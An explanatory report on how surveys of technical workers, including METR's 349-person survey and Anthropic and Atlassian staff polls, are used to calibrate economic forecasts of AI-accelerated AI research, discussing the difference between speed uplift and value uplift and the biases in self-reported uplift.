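# Using surveys of technical workers to calibrate forecasts of AI progress

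## Why forecasts of AI progress need an estimate of how much AI speeds up research

Forecasters of AI progress try to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, such as being able to do all the work of a company's programmers. Many use economic models, which are sets of equations that relate the capabilities of AI systems to the researchers, computing power (compute) and data used to improve them. AI companies now use their own systems in this research, so the equations also need a term for how much AI speeds it up. There is no direct measure of this speedup, so forecasters often rely on surveys in which engineers and researchers estimate how much more they get done with AI than they would without it.

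Uplift is the usual word for the factor by which AI multiplies a worker's productivity. An uplift of 2x means the worker is twice as productive with AI as without it, and 1x means AI makes no difference.

### The feedback loop

Better AI helps researchers, who then build better AI sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. Researchers improve the algorithms that companies use to train AI, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. (In one estimate the paper uses, the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year.) Better algorithms, together with the compute spent on training, produce more capable models, which then help researchers find the next improvement.

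There is little dispute that AI is already helping to build better AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where staff of leading AI companies confirmed that they use their own best models to build better ones. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken hours. Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged. But neither fact shows how much AI speeds up research overall. If writing code was not what held research back, a company could have AI write most of its code and still find better algorithms at nearly the old pace.

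How much AI speeds up research matters because research also tends to get harder, with each further improvement taking more effort as researchers use up the easy discoveries. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it need not follow, since discoveries may get harder faster than AI gets more helpful, or research may run short of something that AI cannot supply. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing.

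Whether that happens depends on elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. To use invented numbers, if 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by 2%, and each 1% increase in capabilities adds 0.1% to research effort, then 1% better algorithms lead to 0.2% more research effort. Because the elasticities are multiplied, estimating any one of them at twice its true value doubles the estimated strength of the loop.

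Experts who agree that the loop exists still disagree widely about where it leads. Toner and colleagues describe four pictures that participants had in mind:

- In the "explosion", AI automates a growing share of research, and a productivity boost of perhaps 20% becomes 10x, then 100x, then 1000x.
- In the "fizzle", automation also spreads, but the research it adds yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early.
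- The "Amdahl's law" picture takes its name from a rule in computing: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less once the other parts set the pace. Here AI writes the code and runs the experiments, and people remain the bottleneck on everything else.
- In the "expanding pie", progress keeps calling for new kinds of human contribution, so people stay central even if research moves very fast.

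A 20% boost today is consistent with all four. To choose among them, a forecaster needs to know how large the boost is now and how quickly it grows as models improve. Even that may not be enough, because Toner and colleagues found that each camp had ready explanations for evidence that seemed to favour the other.

Usable data exist for some parts of the loop, such as the growth of staff and compute at AI companies and the historical pace of algorithmic progress. But Cunningham and colleagues write that they have almost no evidence on the elasticity of research effort to AI capabilities. Surveys of technical workers could provide some.

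### Why surveys supply the estimate

Surveys are not anybody's ideal instrument. They supply the number largely because the alternatives measure something else or have become hard to carry out.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI, are easy to repeat and compare. But they tend to test tasks that a computer can grade easily, and nobody has a good rule for converting a benchmark score into a gain in a researcher's productivity. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists this as one of the drawbacks in the report on its survey of 349 technical workers.

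A randomised controlled trial would be more convincing. It assigns access to AI, or to a particular AI model, at random, so that a difference in outcomes comes from the AI and not from the sort of person who likes using it. Trials are expensive, partly because of what it costs to recruit skilled participants (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). More recently, they have also become harder to run because people don't want to work without AI. METR reported in February 2026 that some software developers had declined to join its second trial, which began in August 2025, for this reason, and that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks observed differ from those of interest. The missing tasks were the ones on which developers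 expected AI to help most, so the trial probably understated the benefit.

Researchers have also estimated the speedup from records of work done with AI. METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated that the agent cut the time their tasks took by a factor of 1.5 to 13. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, used language models to estimate how long each change to the public code of OpenAI's Codex agent would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By this estimate, on 8% of the days a core contributor worked in the second quarter of 2026, their changes would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Both organisations treat their figures as upper bounds because, without AI, people would have built less or built something different rather than spend all those hours.

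Researchers can avoid some of this by asking workers directly how much more they achieve with AI. Surveys are cheap and can cover every kind of work. METR paid about 70% of its survey respondents an average of $200 each, whereas it paid developers in its first trial $150 an hour. Companies can also survey their own staff, which is useful because forecasters are interested in the work inside these companies and outsiders have little access to it. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. Chan and colleagues count staff surveys among the most straightforward measures a company could adopt, and describe self-reports as a less demanding but less objective substitute for trials. However, respondents must imagine a month of work without AI and estimate the difference, which METR considers the method's most severe weakness.

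### Twice as fast at half the job

A survey respondent can accurately report how much AI speeds up some tasks and still give a misleading number for the overall speedup. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing documents and the other four writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. AI then doubles the speed of the pull requests but doesn't speed up the documents. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, so the uplift is 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33x. Asked how much AI helps, this engineer might well think of the pull requests and say 2x.

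The same arithmetic works for any job if the mix of work stays the same. Let *s* be the share of time, before AI, that goes to the tasks AI helps with, and let *g* be the factor by which it speeds them up. Then

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*g*).

When *s* is one half, even an infinitely fast AI gives at most a 2x speedup, because the documents still take four hours. This is Amdahl's law again. Anthropic says it has seen a case of this, in which human code review became a new bottleneck as AI produced more code.

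In practice the mix of tasks changes, because people do more of the tasks that AI has made faster. The answer then depends on whether *s* is the share of time before or after they adopted AI. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) treats this question, among others, as a standard problem of how buyers respond to a change in prices.

### The chain from answer to forecast

A forecaster who starts from a survey has to pass through several quantities, which are easy to confuse because people describe all of them as "how much AI speeds things up":

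survey answer → true uplift of the worker → researcher uplift → overall research speedup → forecast

Surveys measure self-reported uplift, which is the worker's own estimate. This can differ from the true uplift because people misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI, as METR's first trial found, or because they answer a different question from the one the forecaster has in mind. Speed uplift is how many times longer the same tasks would take without AI. Value uplift is how many times more valuable a worker's total output is than it would have been without AI. METR's survey report describes researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data, which would have taken far longer by hand but is not very important to the project. These researchers can truthfully report a large speed uplift and have a small value uplift.

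Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total effective output across coding and non-coding work. A figure that holds for coding may not hold for the whole job. To combine the two kinds of work, economists use a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of its inputs. The result depends heavily on the function's elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, compares the extremes to left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without the other, and to butter and margarine, where either will do.

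The overall speedup for the engineer with the documents depends on this elasticity. If documents and pull requests are like shoes (an elasticity of zero), doubling coding speed gives the 1.33x already worked out. At an elasticity of one, Kwa's formula gives 1.41x. The engineer would drop the documents and reach 2x only if pull requests could replace them entirely. Some evidence from commercial software supports the lower end. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, and find that large gains on single tasks have only partly turned into software that people release and use. For AI research, Kwa infers from the growth in Anthropic's code output that the elasticity between coding and other work is probably at least 0.5, which is too high for the two to be like shoes.

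The overall research speedup is the factor by which AI speeds up a laboratory's AI progress. It depends on compute as well as labour, since researchers need compute to run experiments, so a forecaster who considers only how much faster researchers work will overestimate it. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the elasticity of progress to research labour is 0.55. Under that formula, doubling every researcher's output while compute stays fixed speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

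To turn a present speedup into a forecast, a modeller must also specify how the speedup will change as AI improves, and a relationship that holds for today's models may not hold for later ones. This requires a measure of AI capability. Several models use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them, and a model scores higher for doing better on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that a single score is abstract, so differences between models are more useful. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A modeller can divide the rise in reported uplift between two surveys by the rise in ECI over the same period to estimate how much more productive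 researchers become per point of ECI.

### Calibrating a model and testing it

Calibration means setting a model's unknown parameters so that it agrees with observed data. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of advanced AI, did this in a 2026 update of its model. The group set one parameter so that the model matched its estimate of the current uplift AI gives programmers at leading AI companies. It based that estimate partly on Anthropic's staff survey.

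Testing a model means comparing its predictions with data that wasn't used to set it up. The same group also compared the predictions in *AI 2027*, the detailed scenario it published in 2025, with what had happened since. Progress had run at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace.

A model's agreement with the uplift estimate used to calibrate it is not evidence that the model is right. A model calibrated to an uplift of 2x will show an uplift of 2x today even if the workers' true uplift was 1.4x, and it will carry that error into its forecast. Errors in uplift estimates can also affect tests of a forecast when uplift is one of the things tested. The AI Futures Project found that progress in uplift lagged well behind its other measures, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of what uplift had been when the scenario began.

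## What the surveys asked, who answered and what they said

The error a survey introduces into a model depends on how the question was worded and who chose to answer it. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about uplift in four ways, and published its reasons for doubting the results alongside the results. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff are smaller, but they cover people who build frontier AI. The software company Atlassian has surveyed thousands of developers, and the time savings they reported fell over a period when METR's respondents thought uplift had risen.

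### METR's four questions

One question was about speed uplift. The other three were about value uplift, with value meaning whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". For these, respondents had to estimate:

- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of themselves, equally skilled but without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them;
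- what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI.

If AI doubles the value of someone's work, last month's output would have taken two months without AI, and one month without it would have produced half the value. The number of copies of that person needed to match the output without AI should be a little above two, because people who split a job lose some time coordinating.

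The median answer to the speed question was 3x, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected the speed answers to be higher than the value answers, but the disagreement among the value questions was more surprising. Answers about months and fractions differed noticeably, although METR had designed them to match, and answers about copies were not clearly higher than answers about months. This matters to modellers because rewording a question about roughly the same quantity can raise the reported gain from 40% (1.4x) to 100% (2x). Respondents differed over which version they found most intuitive, and METR got broadly similar results when it used only each person's preferred version.

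METR also asked one of the value questions about the past and the future. The median respondent put uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. Going by these medians, uplift grew by 54% in the first year, and respondents expected it to grow by 25% in the second.

The same people gave all three numbers in one sitting, so the numbers shouldn't be treated as three measurements. The figure for March 2025 depends on how well respondents remember working with weaker tools a year earlier, and someone who believes that AI has improved a lot will probably give a lower number for the past whether or not they remember it. METR notes that 1.3x is close to what developers believed during its first trial, which centred on March 2025, when they thought AI had sped them up by about 32%. But the trial showed that this belief was much too high, so the agreement is only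 between two sets of beliefs. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether their 2.5x forecast matches what they report when the time comes.

### Who answered

METR surveyed a convenience sample, meaning people it could easily reach rather than a random draw from all technical workers. It found most of them through the code-sharing site GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their professional contacts. The sample included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. About half were in the United States and a quarter in Europe. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, programming with AI for 19 months, and using coding agents for 7 months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

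About 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR warns that those who start and finish such a survey may have thought a lot about the topic or hold unusual views on it. When so few reply, a modest difference in willingness to respond can change the sample a great deal. For example, if one in ten people on a mailing list were AI enthusiasts, and they were six times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 40% of the replies.

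Non-response seems more likely to have pushed the results up than down. Within METR's sample, people who used AI more, or who had more experience with it, reported higher value uplift, and they are presumably also the most willing to fill in a long questionnaire about AI. Non-response could still push the results down, since people who are fed up with AI also have reasons to respond.

METR's staff and contacts responded at a much higher rate, which may have biased the results downward. METR staff gave the lowest answers of any group, and METR's contacts are more likely than most people to have heard that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

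About 70% of participants were paid. Payment should have attracted some people with no particular interest in AI, and so reduced enthusiasts' influence on the results. But it may also have attracted people who wanted to finish quickly, and many participants did complain of fatigue. METR thinks respondents may have given larger numbers than they would have after more thought.

Forecasters mostly want to know about uplift inside leading AI companies, but 37% of this sample were academics or PhD students. Many of them probably have smaller budgets for AI tools than an engineer at such a company, and fewer colleagues who use agents all day. METR found that people at startups reported higher uplift, which suggests that the workplace matters. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so their net effect is also unknown. A reasonable guess is that the sample overstates what technical workers in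 general would report but may still understate what staff at a frontier company would report.

### METR's checks on the answers

METR first looked for careless or confused responses. It gave each response points for various anomalies and removed those with more than five points. Respondents got points if, for example, the shares of their working time added up to 150% or more, they claimed longer experience with AI agents than with AI tools in general, or they said in one answer that AI helped them and in another that it held them back. Only about a third of respondents had no points, but METR removed just 10 of 359 (3%). Most of its main results hardly change with a stricter or looser cut-off, though the 3x median for speed is less stable.

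METR also gave points to respondents who thought uplift had fallen or would fall. Someone who said that it had halved since 2025 and would halve again by 2027 would have received six points, enough on their own to be removed from the sample. METR removed only ten respondents, so this can't have moved the medians much. It could matter more in a survey of people who have become disillusioned with AI.

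Among the remaining respondents, answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated. METR takes this as a sign that the answers were broadly consistent, but notes that respondents may have guessed it would compare their answers and adjusted them to fit.

The low answers from METR's staff are harder to interpret. Staff know better than most about the gap between perceived and actual uplift, and may have lowered their estimates to something nearer the truth. METR leans weakly towards this explanation, which would mean that other groups' answers are probably too high. But staff may have overreacted to the old finding and lowered their estimates too far. They may also do different kinds of work from other respondents, or have less freedom to move towards tasks where AI adds a lot of value. In that case their answers could be right for them without being evidence about anyone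 else's. To choose between these explanations, METR would need a measure of its staff's output that doesn't depend on their own opinion.

Seven people answered 10x or more on at least two of the value questions, and METR reviewed their responses in detail. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their accounts of what AI had done for them didn't fit its own sense of what agents can do. One respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The last two hadn't given enough detail to judge.

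These cases are good evidence against claims of 10x, but weaker evidence that the medians are too high. The highest estimates in any noisy set are the most likely to contain large upward errors, so METR would probably have found overstatement among its top seven even if the typical respondent were accurate. Those seven are also only 2% of the sample, so their answers barely affect the median.

As a last check, METR asked participants how much of their salary they would give up to keep AI tools for one month. The median answer was 29%. If pay exactly tracked the value of work, a worker with an uplift of *u* would lose a share 1 − 1/*u* of their pay along with AI, which is 50% at an uplift of 2x and 29% at 1.4x. On that assumption, the median answer corresponds to an uplift at the bottom of METR's range.

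That match may well be a coincidence, and METR considers the salary evidence weak. Pay does not track that value closely, and employers, not workers, capture most of what AI adds. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate salaries from each person's employer and location instead of asking for them. Answers varied enormously, and some people offered more than their entire estimated wage. Nobody actually had to pay. METR suggests that a future survey could take away some participants' AI tools for a month, with a known probability, to give participants a reason to think hard about the price.

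Answers can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Suppose a developer's work last month would have taken 1.4 months without AI, but the developer believes it would have taken two. This developer will answer two months, two copies and half the value, and will offer a large part of their salary to keep the tools. The answers agree because they all come from the same mistaken belief. Comparing answers can expose people who misread a question or clicked through at random, but it can't expose an error that respondents carry from one question to the next. Developers in METR's first trial made an error of this kind, overestimating AI's effect on the time they spent by an average of 40 percentage points.

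### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic publishes some of its staff surveys in system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe a new model's abilities and safety testing. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. Anthropic had enough staff for larger surveys. In 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was among its most capable models, it had surveyed 132 employees for a study of how AI was changing their work.

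According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the 16 respondents estimated that their productivity had risen by between 30% and 700%. The mean was 152% and the median 100%, or 2.52x and 2x as uplift factors. The sample is so small that removing one answer of 700% lowers the mean from 2.52x to about 2.15x. Extreme answers affect the median less, and METR notes that it matches the 2x its own respondents reported for March 2026.

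In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 staff about Claude Mythos Preview on the messaging service Slack, and the average uplift they reported was about 4x. This average is a geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* answers. If three people answer 1.5x, 2x and 9x, the median is 2x, the geometric mean is 3x and the ordinary mean is about 4.2x. METR considers the geometric mean defensible for such data because people plausibly misjudge uplift by a factor, so that doubling the true figure is about as likely as halving it. The geometric mean does not correct for the error if most people err in the same direction.

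The 4x figure for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean of 130 answers, while the 2.52x for Opus 4.6 is an ordinary mean of 16, and the two groups of staff may be quite different. The ratio of the two figures therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview is 59% more useful. A forecaster who used them to estimate how fast uplift is growing would be measuring the differences between the surveys along with any real growth.

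The larger difficulty is knowing what the 4x refers to. Anthropic called it "productivity uplift" in the Mythos Preview card and described it as "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety research group, complains that this leaves the meaning open. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who each fit four hours of work into every hour, meetings and thinking included. That would be an enormous effect, and as the title indicates, Redwood would expect advanced AI much sooner if it were true. (Anthropic later released more information about the poll in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7.)

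A much weaker reading is that the 4x is only a speed uplift, and METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys tend to answer this way. If they did, the 4x should be compared with METR's 3x for speed, not its 2x for value, and most of the apparent gap between the two surveys disappears. Some of the remaining gap could be real, because Anthropic's staff were judging a model that the company had not yet released.

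Anthropic's respondents are much closer than METR's to the people forecasters care about. But they work for the company that makes the product, and many presumably joined because they expected AI to be very powerful, which could lead them to overrate it. The timing of a poll may also matter, because people who have just received a better model may not yet have noticed how much of their week now goes to tasks it hasn't sped up.

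### Atlassian's falling time savings

Surveys of ordinary software developers have much larger samples. In Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), 68% of developers said that generative AI saved them more than ten hours a week. A year later, the share had fallen to 26% according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), or 25% according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026).

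Converting hours saved into speed uplift makes these figures comparable with METR's. If AI saves someone ten hours in a 40-hour week, the same work would have taken 50 hours without it, a speed uplift of 1.25x. The median developer in the 2025 survey saved 11 to 20 hours, an uplift of roughly 1.3x to 1.5x. METR's respondents recalled a value uplift of 1.3x for the same month, so the two surveys roughly agree about March 2025. They differ widely for 2026, when only a quarter of developers saved ten hours or more, which puts the median speed uplift below 1.25x, while METR's respondents reported 3x.

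Chance can't explain a fall of more than 40 percentage points in samples of this size. But the sample also changed, and a different mix of countries or employers could account for part of the drop. In March 2025 a market research firm surveyed 3,500 people for Atlassian, half of them managers, in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Australia and India. The 2026 survey covered just over 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders.

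A change of wording could account for more, and Atlassian has changed its questions before. In 2024 it asked how much AI tools improved developers' productivity, with answers from "not at all" to "extremely". In 2025 it asked how many hours they saved per week, but still presented the result as a jump from the year before. It also wrote that only 38% of developers had reported any time saving in 2024, but that was the share who answered "moderately" or higher, and another 32% had answered "slightly".

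The figure of 68% may also have been too high in the first place. Atlassian cites an estimate that developers spend 16% of their time writing code, which is 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. If the share was similar before AI, even instant coding would not have saved ten hours a week, so much of the saving must have come from other work, such as searching for information and testing. Yet the same developers ranked finding information as their biggest waste of time, and half of them said they lost more than ten hours a week to inefficiencies.

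The fall may also reflect real changes in the work. In the 2026 survey, 87% of professionals agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster, but 65% of developers had extra work reviewing AI-generated code, and 72% agreed that there was more friction in software development than before AI, Inside IT reports. Only 28% noticed less friction, according to InfoQ. People who fill the time they save with more work may also not feel that they are saving any, and so can report few hours saved even if they produce more. In 2025, developers said they used the time they saved mainly to improve code quality and build new features.

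So the drop from 68% to 26% suggests that hours saved are a poor proxy for uplift, especially for measuring change from year to year. It is weak evidence that AI became less useful to developers. The table shows what each survey measured.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Quantity asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed uplift | Median 3x |
| METR | February–April 2026 | Same 349 | Value uplift, three questions | Medians from 1.4x to 2x |
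| METR | February–April 2026 | Same 349 | Value uplift in March 2025, 2026 and 2027 | Medians of 1.3x (recalled), 2x and 2.5x (forecast) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Published February 2026 | 16 staff | "Productivity uplift" | Median 2x, mean 2.52x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 130 staff | "Productivity uplift" | Geometric mean of about 4x |
| Atlassian | March 2025 | 3,500 developers, half of them managers | Hours saved per week | 68% save more than ten hours |
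| Atlassian | Published 2026 | Over 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders | Hours saved per week | 25% or 26% save ten hours or more |

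## Gains in speed and gains in value

METR's respondents estimated their gain in speed at 3x and their gain in value at 2x or less. Both estimates can be right, because when AI makes a task much faster, people do more of it, including work they would not have bothered with before. Economists call this shift towards tasks that now take less time a substitution effect. A worker can correctly estimate how long all those tasks would have taken by hand and still give a number far too high for a model of AI progress, which should use the increase in research completed.

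### A week with dashboards

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. Without AI, all 40 hours go to core work worth 1 unit of value an hour, for a total of 40 units. With AI, core work goes 1.25 times as fast, so the researcher produces the same 40 units in 32 hours and spends the other eight building dashboards. AI makes building dashboards ten times as fast, so those eight hours replace 80 hours of work by hand. That work would have been worth only 0.2 units an hour, so the dashboards add 16 units.

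| | Hours with AI | Hours without AI for the same work | Value in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core work | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| Dashboards | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 40 | 120 | 56 |

Speed uplift is 120 ÷ 40, or 3x. Value uplift is 56 ÷ 40, or 1.4x. A model that used speed uplift would count 100 such researchers as equal to 300 without AI, when they produce the same value as 140.

With AI, an hour spent on dashboards produces 2 units and an hour of core work only 1.25, so it makes sense for the researcher to build dashboards as long as there are results worth displaying. But the 80 hours are a poor measure of the dashboards' value, since the researcher would never have spent 80 hours on them.

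### Old tasks and new tasks

In a May 2026 research note, METR distinguishes two kinds of speed uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work a person would do without it. For the researcher this is 1.25x, because 40 hours of core work now take 32. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work a person does now would take without AI. For the researcher this is 3x. A survey question about how much longer last month's work would have taken without AI is therefore about uplift on new tasks.

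Under assumptions that economists often make, the two speed figures bracket the gain in value:

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks.

The researcher's choices show only that value uplift is between 1.25x and 3x. With AI, they could have stuck to core work and produced 50 units, a gain of 1.25x. They built dashboards instead, so the dashboards must be worth at least the 10 units of core work they displaced. Before AI, they could have built dashboards by hand but didn't, so an hour of that work can't have been worth more than an hour of core work. If it had been worth as much, the 80 hours would count for 80 units, and value uplift would be 120 ÷ 40, or 3x. The exact figure, 1.4x in this case, depends on how much the dashboards are worth.

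Statisticians have the same problem when they measure inflation. They can measure the change in the price of last year's shopping basket, which gives a Laspeyres index, or of this year's, which gives a Paasche index. Neither exactly measures the change in the cost of maintaining the same standard of living, because people buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap. The US National Academies note that indexes with a fixed basket tend to rise faster than the true cost of living. For a worker with AI, hours per task take the place of prices. These are falling, so the old basket of tasks understates the fall and the new basket overstates it. The economist A. A. Konüs derived these inequalities for the cost of living in 1924.

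Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out what has to be true for them to hold for uplift. Apart from some technical conditions, there are three assumptions:

- AI doesn't slow down any of the tasks.
- Workers divide their time so as to produce the most value, both with and without AI. They can only do this if they know how much AI helps with each task.
- Value is homogeneous of degree one, meaning that doing twice as much of every task produces exactly twice the value.

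The second assumption is the easiest to doubt. If the dashboards were worth only 0.05 units per hour of unaided work and the researcher built them for fun, the week would produce 44 units, and the value uplift would be 1.1x, lower than the uplift on old tasks. METR also points out that people act on the uplift they perceive, and that they may spend time on AI now to learn skills that will be useful later. It accepts that such factors could be large enough to reverse the inequalities.

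Even when the assumptions hold, the range between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks can be wide. It is narrow for an engineer who uses AI to write pull requests twice as fast but still writes documents at the old speed. In an eight-hour day, this engineer can produce four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours by hand. Uplift is 1.33x on old tasks and 1.5x on new ones, and the gain in value is 1.41x if the elasticity of substitution is one. When METR instead assumes that pull requests are five times faster, the three figures become 1.67x, 3x and 2.24x.

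So the uplift on new tasks overstates value uplift by 6% in METR's first case and by 34% in the second. Because the overstatement differs between the cases, the measure can also mislead forecasters about the trend. If AI improved from the first case to the second, uplift on new tasks would double while value uplift would grow by 58%.

The geometric mean of the two speed figures, which corresponds to the Fisher index in price statistics, gives exactly the right answer in both of METR's cases. For the researcher with the dashboards, it overstates the gain as 1.94x instead of 1.4x because that researcher built no dashboards before AI.

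### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham compares the effect of AI to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than making all cars cheaper. A Toyota buyer who switches to the Cadillac is better off, but by less than the difference between the old prices, which they were never willing to pay. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than one would expect from its speedup.

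In one of Cunningham's examples, five minutes a day with ChatGPT produce literature reviews that would otherwise have taken eight hours. The speedup is about 100x, and by that measure Cunningham now does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But without ChatGPT, nobody in this position would have given up a whole day's work for the reviews. In another example, from Cunningham and Whitfill, one of them began building apps for personal use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Each app takes minutes but might once have taken months. The author had written almost no personal software before, which the pair take as evidence that it wasn't worth much relative to the time it required. They show that uplift on new tasks like these can overstate the gain in value without limit.

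Cadillac tasks also make it risky to work out uplift from the share of time people spend using AI. Cunningham imagines an invention that cuts the price of gold by 99%. People who spent almost nothing on gold before would seem to gain almost nothing. If they then spend 1% of their income on gold, their new purchases would have cost about twice their income at the old prices, so by that measure they seem twice as rich. Cunningham's calculations show how much this can matter for a 5x speedup on tasks that take up 10% of a person's time:

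| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output if 10% is the share before AI | Gain in output if 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

A survey of how people spend their time today measures the share of time a task takes after people have started using AI. Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up work that substitutes for other work, as in the bottom row. If so, the true gain is near the low end.

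Data on how people worked before AI do not fully solve the problem. METR discusses a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Anthropic's Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks about five times faster. METR thinks the 17% estimate is more likely too high than too low, even though the 11% describes work before AI and so might be expected to make the estimate too low. This is because the fivefold speedup comes from the particular requests people brought to Claude. For example, a translator may bring it passages that would otherwise have gone untranslated, and the speedup on those may not apply to the rest of the job.

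Little evidence exists on how common such tasks are. In METR's study of Claude Code transcripts, one staff member would not have done 3.5 of eight pull requests without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time needed to do all eight by hand. In an internal Anthropic survey that METR cites, staff reported that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work otherwise. These figures don't measure the value of the extra work.

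Cadillac tasks were probably worth something, however. Kwa notes that most METR staff get a speedup of less than 25x on barely useful code. If they spend their time sensibly, code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour of the core code they would otherwise write. This minimum is low, but it means that Cadillac tasks should not be counted as having zero value.

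METR had expected its survey to show a larger gap between speed and value. It was thinking of academics who use AI to make small websites. An academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has a speed uplift of 3.9x, even if AI helps with nothing else. The survey's median of 3x may mean that such cases are rarer than METR thought. But METR also has the impression that people often think of speed when they answer questions about productivity. If some respondents did so on the value questions, their answers would be too high, and the gap would look smaller than it is.

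### Gains that questions about speed miss

Speed uplift can also understate what AI contributes. Suppose the researcher skips the dashboards and spends those eight hours checking a system for security flaws before it launches on Friday. The check would take 60 hours by hand, so without AI nobody would start it. It is worth 100 units if it is finished in time and nothing otherwise. The week's work would have taken 100 hours without AI, a speed uplift of 2.5x, but it is worth 140 units, a value uplift of 3.5x. The bracket fails because value no longer rises in proportion to work, since a security check that is only two-thirds finished is worth nothing.

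For other tasks, respondents have no unaided time to report because they would never have done the work without AI. A biologist who cannot program might use AI to write a simulation that changes the direction of a project. The biologist may well leave the simulation out when asked how much longer the work would have taken by hand. Trials that time people at work can miss such gains too, because some developers in METR's second trial held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

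Questions about speed also don't measure changes in quality. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) proposes subtracting the time later spent on defects from the time saved. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Tools that catch mistakes people would have missed are worth more than the time they save.

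METR still expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value on balance. That seems right for surveys like its own, since anyone with a coding agent can produce large amounts of work of marginal value every day, while opportunities like the security check come up less often. It is less clear for AI research, where a single idea that nobody would otherwise have tested could be worth more than months of routine work.

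### Three ways to ask about value

METR's three value questions are meant to avoid these problems by asking about the worth of the work as a whole. In the simplest case, all three have the same answer. The researcher who produced 56 units in a month with AI would have needed 1.4 months to produce them without it. It would take 1.4 copies of the researcher working without AI to replace the one working with it. Without AI, the researcher would have produced 40 of the 56 units, or 71% of the value, and the reciprocal of that share is 1.4.

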